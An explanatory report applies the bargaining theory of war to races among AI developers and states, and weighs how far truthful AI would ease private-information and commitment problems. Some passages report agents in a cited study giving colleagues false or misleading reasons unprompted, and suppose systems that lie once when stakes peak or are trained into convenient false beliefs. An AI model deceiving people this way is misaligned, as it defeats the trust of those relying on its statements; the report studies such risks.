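# Why rivals fail to agree to slow an AI race, and how much truthful AI would help

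## How the bargaining theory explains costly conflict

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of international relations theory, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want different things, and each has some chance of getting its way by force. Both would usually do better to settle on terms that reflect those chances than to pay for a war and end up with much the same terms. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, and political scientists began to model the idea formally in the 1980s. Most later work builds on James Fearon's version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

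Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the theory, because competition to build AI raises a similar question. If rivals would all prefer a slower, safer pace to an all-out race, why do they not agree on one? A further question is whether having AI systems that did not lie would help them agree.

### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Fearon argues that explaining why wars recur requires explaining why rivals fail to find a deal in advance that both would prefer to fighting. As long as fighting is costly to both sides, both could do better by settling, and both know this before the war starts. Even a state that expects to profit from a war would profit more from the same result without fighting, so the common explanation that leaders fight when they expect the gains to exceed the costs doesn't explain why the two sides failed to agree.

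He finds the same gap in the claim that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Anarchy explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose an option that leaves both worse off.

The argument uses a simple model in which a line from 0 to 1 represents the disputed issue, such as the share of a territory that state A controls. A wants the outcome x to be close to 1, and state B wants it to be close to 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, both measured relative to the value of what is at stake.

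Assume for now that both states are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average result. War is then worth p − cA to A, and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a deal x to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B, who gets 1 − x, prefers the deal whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Every deal that satisfies

p − cA < x < p + cB

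therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so it cannot close while fighting costs anybody anything.

Fearon gives an example in which two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each of them, so neither will accept less than $30. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In the model's terms, p is 0.5, each cost is 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

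If A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, the range of possible deals moves to between $50 and $90 for A, but it is still $40 wide. Relative strength determines where the range lies, and the costs of fighting determine how wide it is. A lopsided rivalry therefore has as many possible deals as an even one, but they are worse for the weaker side.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the issue finely enough. The first assumption matters when the two sides disagree about their chances. If both people in the example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon responds that the two estimates cannot both be right. Rational rivals should know that there is only one true probability, and therefore that a deal exists, even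 if they cannot tell what it is.

### Why rivals miss the deal

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties can fail to reach an available deal. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve (its willingness to endure conflict rather than concede) and can gain by misrepresenting it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is better for everyone fails because someone would later gain by breaking it and no outside authority can enforce it.

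Fearon also considers a third possibility, indivisible stakes. Some issues seem to allow only a few outcomes, and perhaps none of these falls inside the bargaining range. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, the immediate dispute was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which is hard to divide. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that they often do. States can pay each other or trade one issue against another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Nobody proposed that two princes alternate as king of Spain, but Fearon attributes this to the conventions and domestic politics of the time rather than to the throne being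 inherently indivisible.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war. Suppose states A and B both want a territory that only one of them can have, and that it is worth 1 to either. If they fight, A wins with probability p, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more for both. So even when the states can't divide the territory, there is a deal they both prefer to war.

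Suppose the same $100 cannot be divided. A coin toss is worth $50 to each person and a fight is worth $30, so both should prefer the toss. But whoever loses the toss has nothing, while a fight would still be worth $30 on average. Unless something holds the loser to the result, the loser will fight anyway, and both people can see this before the toss. Powell compares the situation to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterward. The same reasoning covers states that like to gamble, since even they should prefer a free lottery to a costly one with the same odds. Powell concludes that rationalist explanations of war come in two kinds, informational problems and commitment problems.

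People often describe the lead in AI as a prize that only one party can hold. If Powell is right, that alone does not rule out a deal. The obstacle would be that a party that did badly under the deal could go back to racing.

### From war to an AI race

The argument requires a costly alternative to a deal, which can be arming as well as war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) extends the argument to arming. States arm to improve their bargaining position, but they could in principle negotiate the same terms and save the money. By Coe and Vaynman's figures, military spending was about 2.2 percent of global output in 2016. Their formal model has a single costly outcome, which they call "war" or "an arms race" interchangeably, because both are expensive ways to preserve one side's power relative to the other's. They add that arming is, if anything, more puzzling than war, because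 war is rare, whereas states arm nearly everywhere and nearly all the time.

In the AI case, the deal is mutual restraint, such as a common limit on how fast the parties develop more powerful systems, and the costly alternative is an unrestrained race. The disputed issue is each party's share of the resulting economic and military advantage, p is the chance that A comes out ahead if everyone races, and the costs include money, neglected safety work and the risk of accidents. A deal lies in the bargaining range if every party prefers it to its prospects in the race. A party with a large lead will therefore refuse restraint that would erase its lead, just as a government with a strong army will refuse an even split of territory.

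Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two causes to the race between states and finds the commitment problem more worrying. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could afterwards constrain that country.

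Fearon himself doubts this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI at or above human level is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so reaching it first would not bring a sudden leap in classical military power. In his older model, cA and cB measure costs relative to the stakes, so a smaller prize makes the same costs weigh more and widens the bargaining range. But leaders act on how large they believe the prize is. In another chapter, Karl Mueller warns that even a mistaken fear of a rival's breakthrough could set off an attack.

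### Where the comparison breaks down

Fearon's model treats war as a single lottery with fixed odds, but a race to build AI lasts for years, during which the parties learn about each other, speed up or slow down, and change their own odds. Coe and Vaynman's model is closer to this, because a state can invest in arms in each period, with some chance of success each time.

A race can also end with no winner. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Each state can win safely, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe that is ruinous for all. The model sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, a necessarily rough figure based on surveys of experts. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the whole value of winning.

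To add such a risk to the $100 example, suppose that a fight has a 15 percent chance of ending with no winner and costing each person a further $100. The value of fighting drops from $30 to $7.50 for each person, and the range of acceptable deals widens to between $7.50 and $92.50. In principle, a shared danger therefore makes agreement easier, but the two sides might still not keep a deal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when two states are nearly level and fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, even if both accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin.

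There are also more than two parties. Roussel and colleagues justify using two by arguing that only a few places have the necessary computing power and talent. That seems reasonable for superpowers but much less so for companies. With five firms, some deal would still leave every firm better off than an all-out race, by the same arithmetic as before, but it would have to meet all five firms' minimum demands at once. Any one firm could hold out for better terms, or stay outside the deal and gain ground while the others held back.

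Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of his model. It is hard to leave out for AI, because an accident could harm people in countries that have no AI industry. Suppose that $15 of each person's $20 cost in the example falls on bystanders. Each fighter then counts only $5 and demands at least $45, so both will consider only splits between $45 and $55. A deal is still possible, but the range is a quarter as wide, and the two have much less reason to look for one. Outsiders' losses therefore work against the effect of shared danger, and which effect is larger depends on how much of the danger the racers expect to fall on themselves.

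Finally, an AI race changes what a state needs its rival to believe. In the standard models of war, a state tries to convince its rival that it is willing to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games by Fearon and Powell to AI, while conceding that those games omit some characteristic features of the competition. In its adaptation, a state that may soon hold a decisive advantage wants to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, because the rival may otherwise attack first.

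### Truthful AI and the claim to test

In this report, a truthful AI is one that does not assert what it believes to be false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls that property honesty and reserves "truthful" for a system whose statements are true, whatever it believes. Whether the system must also answer every question is a separate matter. The race to delegate is a competition in which each party hands more decisions to AI because rivals that do so gain an advantage.

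If private information and commitment problems are the only reasons rational rivals miss a good deal, one simple thesis is that truthful AI would remove the first cause but not the second. Each party could question the other's systems and believe the answers, but the commitment problem would remain. Research on AI agents offers some support for this thesis. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes bargaining failures under unequal information to strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, and infers that general progress in AI may not solve them by default. On that view, more skilled negotiators would not be enough, and truthfulness would be needed. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) supports the claim about commitment, since it says that cooperation can fail without credible commitments even when no agent knows more than another.

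Both halves of this argument could be wrong, though. A system that never lies may still decline to answer, which could leave a rival as ignorant as before. Delaney lists better lie detection as a possible way to make promises between states more credible, since it could expose a leader who signs a treaty without intending to keep it. It would help less with a leader who signs in good faith and later sees an advantage in breaking the treaty.

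## Private information and the incentive to misrepresent

Fearon treats ignorance as only half of an explanation for war, because rivals could avoid a damaging conflict by telling each other what they know. A state that is unsure whether its neighbor would fight over an island can ask, and two AI companies that disagree about which of them is ahead can compare results. He argues that rivals don't do this because each side can also gain from being believed when it says something false.

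### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

Private information can concern strength or resolve. Strength includes weapons, battle plans and what allies would do, and it determines p, the chance that A wins. The more resolved a party is, the lower its cost term, cA or cB. In an AI race, strength includes a company's best unreleased model and its research methods. Resolve is how much money, risk and public anger the company would accept before it agreed to slow down.

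Disagreement about strength can remove the bargaining range. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r. A will accept no less than p − cA, and B no less than r − cB. A deal can satisfy both only if p + r − 1, their combined overconfidence, is smaller than cA + cB, their combined costs. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

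Fearon asks how rational leaders could come to disagree in this way. Strictly rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities, which rules out explanations such as patriotism clouding the leaders' judgment or their analysts reading the same complicated facts differently. That leaves private information. Even then, each side knows that its own estimate leaves out whatever the other side knows, so it should distrust that estimate and want to exchange information.

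Fearon doubts that hidden strength is often a major cause of war. If it were, a government facing a stubborn opponent would sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than it had thought, and diplomatic records would show this. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He suggests that honest differences in judgment may explain more of the disagreement about strength than hidden information does. The same could be true of AI. Two companies could study the same test results and still disagree about which will be ahead in two years, and more disclosure would not settle the question.

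### An example with hidden resolve

Hidden resolve can cause conflict even when both sides agree about their relative strength. In Fearon's model, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, x, and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose A's probability of winning, p, is 0.5 and its cost of conflict, cA, is 0.1. B knows its own cost of conflict, cB, but A knows only that cB is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

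B keeps 1 − x if it accepts and expects 0.5 − cB if it fights, so it fights whenever cB is less than x − 0.5. A demand of 0.5 is therefore safe. Above that, the chance of conflict is (x − 0.5)/0.4, and A's expected payoff is

0.4 × (x − 0.5)/0.4 + x × (0.9 − x)/0.4,

where the first term covers conflict, which is worth 0.4 to A, and the second covers acceptance.

| A's demand | Chance of conflict | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
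|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.531 | 0.453 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.531 | 0.328 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 |

A's best demand is 0.65, which leads to conflict with probability 0.375. If A demanded another 0.01, it would get slightly more whenever B accepted, but the added risk of conflict would cancel the gain. The two sides' expected payoffs add up to about 0.934 out of a possible 1, so they lose about 0.066 on average to conflicts that neither wanted.

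A rationally makes a demand that it knows may start a conflict, because the safe demand would give up too much to the many versions of B that would have conceded more. A would settle for 0.5 only if its own cost of conflict were at least 0.4, four times what the example assumes. Fearon proves that, for a broad range of assumptions about B's cost, some risk of war remains whenever A's own cost is low enough. Under complete information, A would know exactly how much B would concede, so it would never run this risk.

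Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concluded from this logic that whatever decides whether two sides fight must be something at least one of them cannot see, because they can build anything they both know into the terms of a deal. Outside observers usually can't see it either. In the example, someone who knew p, cA and the range of cB could work out that conflict follows about three times in eight, but could not predict whether it would follow in a particular case. Gartzke compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

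The shared danger in an AI race could change A's calculation. Adding the same 15 percent risk of disaster as in the $100 example lowers the value of conflict by 0.225 for each side. A can now demand 0.725 with no risk of refusal. It is as uncertain about B as before, but asking for more is no longer worth the risk because A would lose too much if B refused.

This works only if the two sides agree about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even parties trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If A can't tell how seriously B takes the risk of disaster, A again has to guess how much B expects to lose by racing.

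### Why announcements change nothing

A could ask B about its costs before making a demand. Fearon adds this step to the model by letting B make any announcement it likes, at no cost, before A moves. He shows that the announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

Suppose A would demand 0.55 after hearing "we will fight" and 0.75 after hearing "we would rather settle." A version of B willing to accept the demand for 0.75 would keep 0.25 if it said it would rather settle, but 0.45 if it said it would fight. Every version of B that might have accepted the higher demand therefore says it will fight, whether or not that is true.

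Only versions of B that would reject 0.75 are left to make the milder announcement. Demanding 0.75 after that announcement would therefore be certain to start a conflict, and A would never do that when it could have 0.5 for certain. So A cannot respond differently to any two announcements that B actually uses.

A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and it is the demand A would make with no announcement. An announcement may shift A's beliefs a little, but across all the announcements B might make, those beliefs must average out to what A believed at the start. A demand that is best after every announcement must therefore also be best without one. In the example that demand is 0.65, and the chance of conflict stays at 0.375. If B really would fight, it gains nothing by saying so, because it would say the same thing if it were bluffing.

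Fearon proves this result only for cases where A does not choose randomly among several demands, and conjectures that it holds otherwise. Announcements can be credible if the parties meet often enough in similar disputes to build reputations for honesty. Economists have also described other kinds of bargaining in which a statement alone can credibly show that a party is willing to negotiate seriously. The argument also assumes that B can make the announcement whether or not it is true, which would not be so if a truthful AI spoke for B.

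### Costly signals

If words are not enough to convince a rival, a party can send a costly signal. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. A bluffer may be able to send the same signal, so it is informative only if a less resolved or less capable party would not find it worth sending.

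Acts that risk war meet this condition especially well. A state willing to fight has less to fear from mobilizing its army than one that is bluffing, so mobilization helps rivals tell the two apart. But it also makes war more likely. Fearon concludes that a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, and that the ability to send costly signals can raise the overall risk of war. States sometimes use war itself as the signal. A rising power may pick a fight to prove that it is stronger than others realize, and a small nation may fight a losing war so that its neighbors learn it is hard to subdue.

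*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) examines what happens to signaling when the danger of war is removed. In its model, leaders who settle may be punished politically at home, and a mediator wants to rule out war completely. If the mediator guarantees peace whatever the leaders say, no leader risks anything by exaggerating. Leaders of every type then send whichever message brings the best terms, so the mediator learns nothing from the messages.

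Peace is still possible in Liu's model if the prize is large enough to give each side what its strongest version would expect from war. The example above meets this condition. The most resolved B expects 0.5 from conflict and A expects 0.4, so a mediator who could impose a settlement giving A 0.45 would prevent conflict without learning anything about B. But A would have reason to object, since it expects 0.556 from making its own risky demand.

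In an AI race, many of the actions that would prove a party's resolve are also ways of racing. A company that buys enough chips for a huge training run shows that it is serious, but it also gives its rivals a reason to buy more. *Demonstrating Restraint* deals with signals of restraint, which have to prove that a party will hold back.

### July 1914 and the Russo-Japanese War

Fearon uses the crisis before the First World War to show how diplomacy can fail when a state's willingness to fight is hidden. Early in July 1914, German leaders secretly endorsed an Austrian plan to crush Serbia. On July 21, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This had little effect, because Berlin had expected such a warning. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had cabled his ambassador in London that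 there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

German leaders treated signs of British resolve in much the same way. On July 26, their ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, said he worried that France and Britain might think Germany was bluffing and promise to support Russia as a bluff of their own.

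Bethmann also concealed the extent of German support for Austria. If it became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could lose him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and he pretended to cooperate with British proposals for a peace conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until about July 29, when Austria and Germany were already finding it hard to back down. Leaders also believed that striking first brought a large advantage, so relatively few military signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

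The 1904 war between Japan and Russia illustrates how a country's strength can be hidden from its rival. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the council that decided for war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to far more than 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army.

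Japan repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, and Russia refused them because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Sharing Japan's estimate of its chances in a war might have changed Russian minds, but Japan had no good way to do it. Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim that the Japanese army was excellent. A detailed account of how Japan planned to win would have been more convincing, but it would have helped Russia prepare and so made the plan less likely to succeed.

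The two cases suggest different remedies. On Fearon's reading, a way to make true warnings believable might have been enough in July 1914. Japan also had the problem that the evidence was a military asset, so even a perfectly trusted messenger could not have delivered it without giving away some of the advantage.

### What AI rivals can hide

AI developers can conceal the strength they have in unreleased models, algorithms and security arrangements. They can also conceal how willing they are to pause.

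Outsiders know most about released models, because they can test them. According to the *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the current standard is to assess a single model's risks when it is publicly deployed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with broader access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models wrote out while working. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was moving. The exercise shows that developers can share sensitive information under controlled conditions, but they shared it with an outside evaluator studying safety. Showing the same material to a competitor would be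 a much larger step.

A developer is in Japan's position with its algorithms and security, because proving how good they are would make them less useful. If a company explained its training methods to prove its lead, rivals could copy them. Describing its defenses in detail would help attackers break in. Capabilities are somewhat easier to reveal, since a company can let others see what a model does without explaining how it was built.

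*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states also have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards behind the AI they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security. It adds that the developers who supply this AI face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. A government could therefore sincerely overrate its own AI, and then even honest answers from its officials would not reveal how well the AI works.

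Willingness to pause is hard to observe because anyone can claim it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and other leaders of American AI firms soon expressed support. A company that wanted a common slowdown would express support, but so would one that hoped to catch up while the others held back. The statements may carry some information, since a company that endorsed a slowdown and then raced ahead might lose the trust of its employees or customers, but they are weak evidence of what any company would give up to slow down.

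Secrecy and racing also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, and Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes it harder to stop racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and both face a growing risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the fear of disaster can be enough to make both hold back. When a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, the commitment problem gets worse, because the longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempted it is to break an understanding to go slowly.

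They may understate the harm from secrecy, because they assume in their model that hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor danger until deployment. But METR ran its exercise to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, and found that these agents were already doing significant engineering work there. A hidden AI model could therefore help its owner pull further ahead, and expose everyone to risk, before any outsider knew it existed.

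### When firms try to trade

A company might try to pay a rival to delay a new model. The rival knows how much profit it would lose by waiting, and the company knows how much it would gain, but neither knows the other's figure. The rival therefore has a reason to exaggerate its loss, and the company has a reason to play down its gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and spread over overlapping ranges, so neither can be sure in advance that a trade makes sense. If both take part voluntarily, no outsider subsidizes them, and each will misstate its value when doing so benefits it, then no set of rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

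In the main example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One such procedure has both name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 0.5 does best to ask for about 0.58, and a buyer with a value of 0.7 does best to offer 0.55. They fail to trade, although a price of 0.6 would have suited both. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by paying a subsidy of 1/6, but that equals the entire expected gain from trade.

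The theorem does not apply if everybody knows that the buyer's value is higher, since a price between the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values will then always work. Two firms that both know a delay is worth far more to one than it costs the other could therefore reach a deal without learning each other's exact valuations. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites a long line of work showing that trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but only a handful of companies could sell a delay at the frontier of AI.

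## What a truthful AI would have to reveal

The buyers and sellers in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem miss good trades because each misstates its value whenever it benefits from doing so. An AI system that could not lie would remedy this only if it also knew the private fact and answered when the rival asked, and if the rival believed the answer. The owner would also have to agree to use the system and have no way to pass the lie through a person or another system.

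Current models don't meet even the basic standard. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) found that 107 of 135 agents running on openly downloadable models gave colleagues in a simulated office false or misleading reasons while serving a user's private wishes, although nobody had told them to deceive.

### What the system knows and whether it answers

Some private facts are in files that an AI system could read, such as test results for an unreleased model or the positions of army units. Others exist only in the minds of a few leaders. A chief executive may know how much revenue she would give up before agreeing to slow down, without having written the figure down. An AI system without access to that figure can truthfully answer "I don't know."

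An owner could also mislead its own system. Evans and colleagues would call that system honest but not truthful, because it would believe the false things it said. If developers reward a system for a useful falsehood while penalizing dishonesty, training may lead it to believe the falsehood, a failure that Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. A developer could also cause this on purpose, perhaps changing the system's belief only when necessary. For example, a company could make its negotiating system sincerely overrate the company's next model.

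Evans and colleagues therefore prefer to judge the statements themselves. They would penalize "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. They would also hold developers and owners responsible for misleading their own systems. But someone still has to establish the facts, and when a statement concerns a secret, the people who could show it is false usually work for the system's owner.

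A system that never makes a statement is both honest and truthful. Evans and colleagues want systems to be free to stay silent in almost all cases, and they suggest that a system could protect secrets by refusing every question on a sensitive subject, so that no single refusal gives anything away. Owners may find it easy to make a system stay silent. In the simulated office, Taraz and colleagues found that a strong instruction to protect confidences cut disclosure of the user's secret from 71 percent to 1 percent.

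A system can also mislead by choosing which true things to say. Evans and colleagues propose "truthfulness amplification", in which users ask further questions, such as whether the system has told them everything it knows, or whether a knowledgeable third party would call the conversation misleading. This works only if the system answers, and they hope most systems would, because people would find a refusal suspicious. That is in tension with their advice on secrets, which requires that a refusal reveal nothing.

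### Whether the rival believes it

A state that distrusts its rival's words will also distrust the rival's claim to have an AI that can't lie. Evans and colleagues propose that independent bodies test and certify systems. The distrustful state would still need to know that it was talking to the certified system and not to an altered copy. Evans and colleagues know of no general way to verify software on someone else's computer without trusting some part of that computer. They suggest occasional audits instead, and a developer that swapped in a different system would lose its certification. That threat should work on a company that depends on its customers' continued trust. A government close to war, or a developer about to gain a decisive advantage, may care much less about losing certification.

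A record of accurate answers also offers limited reassurance. A system could answer thousands of routine questions accurately and then lie once, when the stakes are highest and the rival most needs to trust the answer.

Evans and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think a little trust can produce more. Someone who would not lie outright about which system they have deployed can use that system to back up smaller claims. In a race, however, a rival could gain as much by lying about the system as by lying about the secret, so rivals may lack the trust they need to begin. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds a commercial reason for caution, arguing that AI firms can increase use of their products by making them seem trustworthy, without giving users evidence they can check.

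Even a trusted system leaves its owner other ways to lie. Evans and colleagues describe a company that lies through a spokesperson who believes what she says, though her colleagues know it is false. If a truthful AI had represented Germany in London in July 1914, Bethmann Hollweg could have kept the secret promise of support for Austria out of its files and let it deny the plan in good faith. He could also have left the denial to his ambassador. The British could have partly protected themselves by ignoring anything that did not come through the certified system and asking that system which records it could not see.

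Finally, the owner may refuse to use the system at all, though refusing may reveal almost as much as answering. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parties can't credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it, so an owner may refuse even when sharing the facts would benefit both sides.

### When silence becomes an admission

Assume now that both sides trust the system completely. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a party that can prove the truth, but cannot fake proof, may end up revealing everything voluntarily. Economists call this unraveling.

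In the earlier example of hidden resolve, each side has an even chance of winning, conflict costs A 0.1, and A knows only that B's cost, cB, is between 0 and 0.4. This time, the two sides agree to split the savings from avoiding conflict evenly, instead of A making a final demand. A's share is then 0.45 plus half of what it believes cB to be, so B wants A to believe that cB is low.

If every version of B stayed silent, A would assume the average cost of 0.2 and take 0.55. But a B whose cost is 0.1 could prove it and bring A's share down to 0.50, and every B with a cost below 0.2 has a similar reason to reveal it. Once they all do, A knows that a silent B has a cost between 0.2 and 0.4, so it assumes 0.3 and takes 0.60. Then every B with a cost below 0.3 wants to reveal it too. This continues until A treats silence as proof that B's cost is 0.4, the highest possible.

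The argument depends on A knowing that B has the evidence. If B's system might lack the evidence, silence proves much less, which gives B a reason to keep the evidence from it. Unraveling can also stop early if proving its cost would harm B, which could happen if the proof gives away a military or commercial secret. A B whose cost is only slightly below the average then gains too little from the proof to accept that harm. Unraveling can also fail if A is naive and doesn't ask why B is silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) cites earlier work on all three obstacles.

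B could also bind its system to silence in advance. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which a helpful AI knows whether a defender is strong. When the defender is strong, the AI has every reason to prove it and deter the attacker, so the attacker can read silence as a sign of weakness. The paper also proves that an informed AI can leave the defender worse off on average than having no AI. A binding commitment to reveal nothing would avoid this loss, but without one the attacker has no reason to believe that the AI would stay silent if the defender were strong. The refusals that Evans and colleagues recommend would face the same problem, because they hide a secret only if the owner keeps refusing even when the truth would help.

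### Who gains from disclosure

Unraveling can also fail because the informed party gains nothing from revealing everything it knows. Ali and colleagues describe a buyer who can prove what a product is worth to her before the seller names a final price. If she proves it, the seller charges that amount, leaving her no gain. B was in the same position in the original example, where A made one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A's demand plays the role of the seller's price, since B must meet it to keep the peace.

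Suppose B's system tells A exactly what cB is. A then demands 0.5 + cB, the most that B will accept, so the chance of conflict falls from 0.375 to zero. Since cB averages 0.2, A's expected payoff rises from about 0.556 to 0.7, while B's falls from about 0.378 to 0.3. Disclosure saves the 0.066 that the two sides together used to lose to conflict, but A takes all of it and a further 0.078 from B.

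No version of B gains from disclosure. If B's cost of fighting is below 0.15, it would have rejected A's old demand of 0.65 and fought. After disclosure, it accepts a deal worth exactly as much to it as fighting. If B's cost is higher, it used to keep 0.35 and now keeps less, down to 0.10 for the least resolved version.

So B needs compensation before it will accept the system, and the amount depends on when the two sides negotiate. If they agree on a rule for future disputes before B knows what its costs will be, any payment between 0.078 and 0.144 leaves both better off on average.

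If B already knows its cost, A may be able to pay far less. Suppose A offers 0.01 to any B that lets the system answer. A B with a cost below 0.15 loses nothing by disclosing, so it takes the money. A can then infer that any B that refuses has a higher cost, so it demands more from those that do. That gives the lowest-cost versions of B still refusing a reason to accept too, and eventually every version accepts. B then expects 0.31, down from 0.378 before the offer, so it would be better off under a rule that stopped A from asking.

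Some laws restrict this kind of question. Since 2008, the United States has prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Ali and colleagues note that such rules stem from a worry that letting people disclose information can in practice compel them to disclose it. Evans and colleagues suggest that asking AI systems certain questions could be made illegal.

B's system could also reveal only whether cB is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.15, or above 0.15. A's best demands are then 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, and B accepts each one. A could ask for slightly more, but within each band the risk of refusal outweighs the gain. There is no conflict, no version of B does worse than before, and nearly all of those with costs below 0.15 do better.

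| What A learns and how they divide the stakes | Chance of conflict | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; A makes a final demand | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| Exact cB; A makes a final demand | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Only the band; A makes a final demand | 0 | 0.606 | 0.394 |
| Exact cB; they split the savings evenly | 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 |

Partial disclosure is the only arrangement in the table that leaves both sides better off than before without any payment. With an even split, A does slightly worse than it did with its risky demand, so A would object.

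Ali and colleagues prove that many outcomes are possible when B, the informed party, cannot gain from full disclosure and a few technical conditions hold. Almost any division of the gains that B could reach by committing in advance to a disclosure rule can also arise when B chooses what to prove without such a commitment. Some of these outcomes are better for B than having no way to prove anything, and others are worse. Which one occurs depends partly on what A concludes when B declines to be more specific. The follow-up questions that protect users from half-truths could therefore hurt B here, because A could keep asking until it had the exact figure.

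### Resolve that leaders have not yet formed

In the example, B knows its own cost from the start. Real leaders may not know how much they would endure until they have to choose. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Part of the answer may be that the British did not know, since the cabinet remained divided over war until the first days of August. A truthful AI with access to every government file could only have reported that nobody had decided. An AI company's board is in a similar position if it has never discussed how much profit it would give up for a pause.

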